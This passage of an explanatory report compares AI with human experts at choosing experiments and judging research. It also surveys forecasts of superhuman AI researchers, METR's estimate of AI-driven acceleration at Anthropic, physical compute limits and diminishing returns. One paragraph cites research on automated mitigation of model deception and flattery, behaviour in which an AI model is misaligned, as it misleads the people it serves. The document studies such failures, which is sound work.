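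The persuasion prediction looks less certain overall than the forecasting one. In experiments with models that are now old, AI beat motivated amateurs and at least matched professionals at writing messages. Its leads were moderate, though, and a campaign with enough canvassers could probably make up for them. AI's larger advantage is that it can hold a million persuasive conversations at once.

### Choosing experiments

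Forecasters and persuaders deal with a world they don't control, whereas researchers can choose which part of it to examine next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models and people make that choice. They set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The test works as follows:

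1. The person or model describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate AI, the same one for everybody, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results.
3. The person or model studies the report and proposes another experiment, until they have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.
4. Hidden data decide the final score.

The separate AI keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much chip time each side needed to reach the same score. If the best expert's final score took 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied widely between problems.

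An expert with 2.3 times as much chip time would be expected to do as well as the model, so an efficiency ratio of 2.3 is not a qualitative advantage. However, the ratio measures only how soon the model reached the expert's score, not what it achieved afterwards. It also excludes cost, which differed far more, with an average attempt costing $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The ratio has been growing fast, which makes it relevant to projections.

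Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, with the existing literature. It found no component that was new in itself. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result doesn't show that AI is less creative. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods well was apparently the best strategy for both the models and the experts.

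The experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a rise from 80.0% to 80.4% may be luck. The best experts measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result held up.

Efficiency also seemed to depend on having a clear target. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems. The comparison is also unfair to the AI because the experts could see the scoring method, though real research seldom has one.

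One of their side experiments directly measures how much unpredictability limits forecasts, which nobody can do for elections. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then ran 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. That variation means the lowest possible prediction error is at least 0.21, while repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61. The best models' error was about halfway between the two, so much of their remaining error is not due to chance in training.

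AI also did well in another test with measurable goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

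### Judging which research is worth doing

AI has done much worse at judging research proposals that nobody has tried yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Almost all the models were close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

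Baig and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Ability in other fields evidently does not carry over to this test.

What the test measures is less clear. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues let them talk in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only confident judgments with a clear difference between the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. The reply conceded this, but argued that varying how long the models reason is a fairer way to let them think more.

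A deeper problem is that the researchers' opinions count as the correct answers. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, just as AlphaGo would have lost marks for move 37 if professionals had graded it on sight. A score near chance could mean bad judgment, tastes that researchers don't share, or bad luck on 92 pairs. The only way to find out which is to carry out the proposals.

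Other tests also find AI weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on the specific approaches. This test also measures resemblance to people, so a brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 would count against the model.

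### Why these results don't combine into one gap

In the same few months, AI was more efficient than experts at choosing experiments, about equal to them at forecasting and apparently worse at judging proposals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the ordinary office work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability.

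AI does not lead on every skill here, so any single figure for its lead over people would depend mostly on how someone weighted the tasks. When a job needs several skills, a weakness in one can also offset a lead in another. If an AI gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment as an expert but picks questions that are half as valuable, its research is worth only 1.15 times as much as the expert's. If the expert picks the questions and the AI does the rest, the research is worth the full 2.3 times as much.

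AI's clearest leads are on tasks that can be scored quickly. Developers can train a model on such tasks millions of times, as they did with chess, so the pattern probably reflects a real difference in ability. But a lead is also easiest to detect on these tasks. When people can grade an answer only by their own opinion, they would struggle to distinguish an AI that was far better than them from one that was wrong.

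## Projections of how large the gap could grow

Head-to-head tests compare AI with the best people available. Forecasters have to describe ability that no person has, so they usually extrapolate upwards from the differences between people.

### Levels above the best human

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines several levels of AI capability, from matching the best humans to exceeding them. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

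| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automates all coding at an AI company and matches its best researcher's taste |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

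The group measures these leads in standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the median, one in 44 is more than two above, and one in 740 is more than three above. To place an AI on this scale:

1. Imagine drawing researchers from as many parallel Earths as necessary.
2. Find the share of them that the AI would outperform.
3. Look up how many standard deviations above the median that share corresponds to.

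In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best is probably about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligent researcher has to be 6.2 standard deviations above that person, or 9.3 above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

The bar also depends on how many people are compared. The best of two million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, which raises the bar from 9.3 to 14.7. The group therefore fixes the population for artificial superintelligence by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job.

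### What ten times more effective compute might buy

Ryan Greenblatt tried to connect this kind of measure to computing power in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025). He starts from the moment when AI can do all of an AI company's research. He guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies of its AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher.

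Better algorithms then raise effective compute tenfold. Greenblatt guesses that this could buy all of the following:

- **Copies:** three times as many, or 60,000.
- **Speed:** 1.25 times as fast, or 62.5 times human speed.
- **Quality:** either a rank 20 times better or a gain of 1.2 standard deviations.

The two versions of the last item produce very different results. Measured by rank, an AI as good as the tenth-best researcher moves up to rank 0.5, the level of the best person you would find on two Earths. Measured in standard deviations, in a field of two million people, the AI rises from 4.4 to 5.6 standard deviations above the median. About one person in 100 million is that good, so you would have to search about 50 Earths to find one.

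Greenblatt's middle guess was that AI would achieve six of these tenfold steps in the first year after taking over the research. The company would then have about 20 million copies of the AI working at 200 times human speed. Each copy would match the best AI researcher from about six million Earths if ability is measured by rank, or from more than 10²⁴ Earths if it is measured by standard deviations.

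Beyond the human range, he prefers to measure in standard deviations rather than ranks, because ranks seem to grow too slowly there. He argues that the best Go program we could build would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths. His six steps lead to about 11 standard deviations above the median, but he also expects human variation to run out at around seven to nine, so 11 would not describe any possible person.

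A bell curve predicts extremes poorly, even for something as simple as height. American men average about 175 centimeters, with a standard deviation of about seven. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 centimeters tall, almost 14 standard deviations above the average. The curve implies that nobody so tall should have lived. Wadlow had an overactive pituitary gland, so his height had a different cause from the ordinary differences between men. An AI's abilities also have different causes from the differences between people, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the curve that describes human abilities.

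The 1.2 figure is uncertain too. Greenblatt based it partly on exam results, where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. When he instead used the link between people's brain size and IQ, his estimates reached up to six standard deviations per tenfold step. At that upper rate, six steps would add 36 standard deviations instead of about seven.

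Even if the number of standard deviations were correct, we could not infer from it what the AI could achieve. Greenblatt points out that the best AI researchers get far more out of their experiments than typical researchers do, which suggests that extra ability is valuable in AI research. But the returns to extra ability could still fall sharply just beyond the human range, where nobody has been able to observe them.

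### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Greenblatt's projection requires AI to accelerate its own development. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how far this had gone at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

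| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figure for all developers could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

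Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

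*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. AI could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but no faster than before at judging which research is worth doing.

### The November 2026 forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

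They start from METR's numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Several methods gave similar dates. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and a projection of staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Among runs of the group's main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the middle date was February 2027. These methods rely heavily on evidence from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

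The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group changed its assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their original scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75%.

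These dates are estimates of when AI might match the best people. The size of any lead after that depends on how fast AI keeps improving. In some simulations of the 2025 model, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

### How much room physics leaves

A limit on effective compute could eventually stop the growth. In Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimated how far away that limit is, setting aside regulation and other human constraints.

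| Source of growth | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹² times |
| Better chip technology | About 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10⁵ times |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | About 10⁹ times more |

Multiplying the first three gives 10²³, and including the last gives 10³². If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, it would reach the limit on Earth in 23 years.

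Davidson bases the software estimate on a comparison with human learning. He estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning, and he assumed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, software that learned as efficiently as a person could reduce training computation by a factor of 10⁵. He multiplies this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because human learning is itself far from ideal. For example, people spend little of their time studying, and evolution is a blind search. The total is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, and he takes the middle of that range.

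The chip estimate uses *Landauer's limit*, the minimum heat that physics allows for erasing a bit. Erasing means resetting the bit to 0 whatever it was before. At room temperature, one joule allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson assumes about ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle exceed that limit.

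The same law gives a limit for the human brain, which uses about 20 watts:

1. The minimum heat per erasure is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature.
2. Body temperature is 310 kelvins, so each erasure takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
3. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, which is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

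A common estimate is that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to do what a brain does. At Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, the brain's power would allow about seven million times as many erasures a second, but that ratio overstates how much more a perfect brain could think. Even an ideal chip might need ten erasures for a simple multiplication. A brain also has to use energy to keep its cells alive and to send signals over long distances, and Landauer's minimum applies only to processes that run extremely slowly.

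The figure of 10¹⁵ is also very uncertain. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating it and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Davidson's 10²⁴ operations correspond to 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. With Carlsmith's range, the first part of the software estimate could be a factor of 10³ to 10⁷.

None of these numbers measures intelligence. A device that erased 7 × 10²¹ random bits a second would produce 20 watts of heat without doing any thinking. AlphaZero played better chess than Deep Blue with far less searching, and an adult's brain uses roughly the same power whether or not that person can do algebra. Davidson's limits therefore allow an enormous gap but don't show that there will be one. On some tasks, extra compute will hardly help anyone, because the best known method is already close to a proven limit or the result depends on chance.

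### Reasons to expect diminishing returns

Progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. AI researcher François Chollet argued this in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Like Henrich, he argued that most human ability is in books, tools and institutions rather than in brains, so a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into other limits. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet exponentially more effort has produced only roughly linear progress.

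Chollet added that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have an exceptional impact, but the evidence supports this claim less well. In a long-running American study of mathematically gifted children, those in the top quarter of the top 1% in ability at age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter of that group.

His point about surroundings is stronger, but it applies mainly to a single mind. A company that can run millions of copies of an AI can have them build the tools and write the literature that a single copy would lack.

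In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. That efficiency has an upper limit. Suppose a learner must work out which of 1,000 equally likely rules is correct, and each observation gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least ten observations to be sure, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. If a clever person needs 20, a perfect learner is at most twice as efficient. Nobody knows how close people are to the limit on harder problems, and a machine could still be ahead in speed and memory.

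The best data on diminishing returns come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. The paper found similar declines in progress per researcher in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

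Bloom and colleagues' result depends partly on treating every doubling as equal progress. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300. By 2014, doubling the count on a large chip meant adding billions. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. But if each doubling brings users the same benefit, as it does for some kinds of forecasts, Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure.

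### More researchers and new methods

An obvious reply is that AI can supply more researchers. The decline in chip research works out at about 14% more effort for each doubling. Suppose AI made the research workforce 1,000 times as productive overnight and then stopped growing:

- The first 20 doublings, which would once have taken at least 40 years, would take ten weeks.
- The first 50 would take about eleven and a half years.
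- After that, each doubling would take about two years again, and then longer.

Twenty doublings is a factor of a million, which is about how much Davidson thinks chip technology can still improve. So diminishing returns of the size that Bloom and colleagues measured would not prevent a huge jump, though they would slow progress later unless the workforce kept growing.

However, this calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips. If a project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast.

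AI research involves less waiting of this kind, but its experiments use a lot of computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes the skeptics' argument that researchers will eventually have made their experiments as efficient as possible, while new ideas will keep requiring more and larger experiments. In that case, adding more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. Better judgment about which experiments to run would help, and TasteVal suggests that AI already has some advantage there.

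Sometimes a new method also makes the old experiments unnecessary. In the hardest category of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, the best scores hardly improved for about ten years and were around 40 out of 100 in 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised them to almost 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months, and AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. Extrapolating from the ten flat years would have suggested that the field had little room left to improve, and professional Go looked equally stagnant before AlphaGo.

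A measured decline in productivity may therefore come from the methods people are using rather than from the subject. But nobody can predict when a better method will appear, or whether every field has one.

### Three curves

These arguments lead to three simple projections of the gap. Suppose AI leads people by 10 points today on a scale with no maximum, and gains another 10 in the next year.

- **Leveling off:** Each year's gain is 70% of the previous year's, because the remaining improvements are harder and AI adds too little to compensate. The lead never reaches 44 points.
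- **Steady growth:** AI gains 10 points every year, because growth in researchers and computing power just makes up for the increasing difficulty.
- **Growth that feeds on itself:** Each 10 points takes 80% as long as the last, because better AI speeds up research by more than the problems get harder.

| Years from now | Leveling off | Steady growth | Feeding on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
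| 2 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 32 | 40 | 51 |
| 4 | 35 | 50 | 82 |
| 5 | 38 | 60 | Infinite |

The gap cannot actually become infinite in five years. Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of friction to slow self-reinforcing growth well before that point, bending the curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows at what level this would happen. If growth reinforced itself for three years and then leveled off, AI could still be much further ahead for a long time than it would be under steady growth.

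In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the middle case. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. Later evidence from METR makes the faster cases more likely, but it can't show whether the doublings would keep getting faster.

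The most useful indicator is how long AI takes to make equal gains. This time lengthens if progress is leveling off, stays the same if growth is steady, and shortens if each advance speeds up the next. The scale has to leave room for higher scores, because results on any test flatten once models answer nearly all the questions. Spending also matters, because a company that suddenly buys far more chips can improve its models faster without any help from AI.

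After two years, the three curves are only a few points apart, and real measurements are noisy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a straight line and one that reaches infinity on a definite date, to four measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines fitted best overall, and the line for models that reason before answering was two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. The speedup from a single new method can therefore look like growth that feeds on itself. But several other curves fitted each measure about as well, and the data ended before most of the period that METR studied.

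In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists rival explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The company might have been catching up with competitors, or it might have trained an unusually large model, using up some of its future gains early. In either case, progress should return to its old pace. If instead AI had learned general skills that make further learning easier, or had made researchers much faster, the acceleration should continue through later models.

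A deliberate slowdown would make the curves even harder to tell apart. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a November report that Anthropic had paused training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If other companies did the same, progress would level off even if AI were far from a limit. To distinguish a slowdown from a limit, researchers would have to measure how much improvement each unit of computing power and each experiment still produced.
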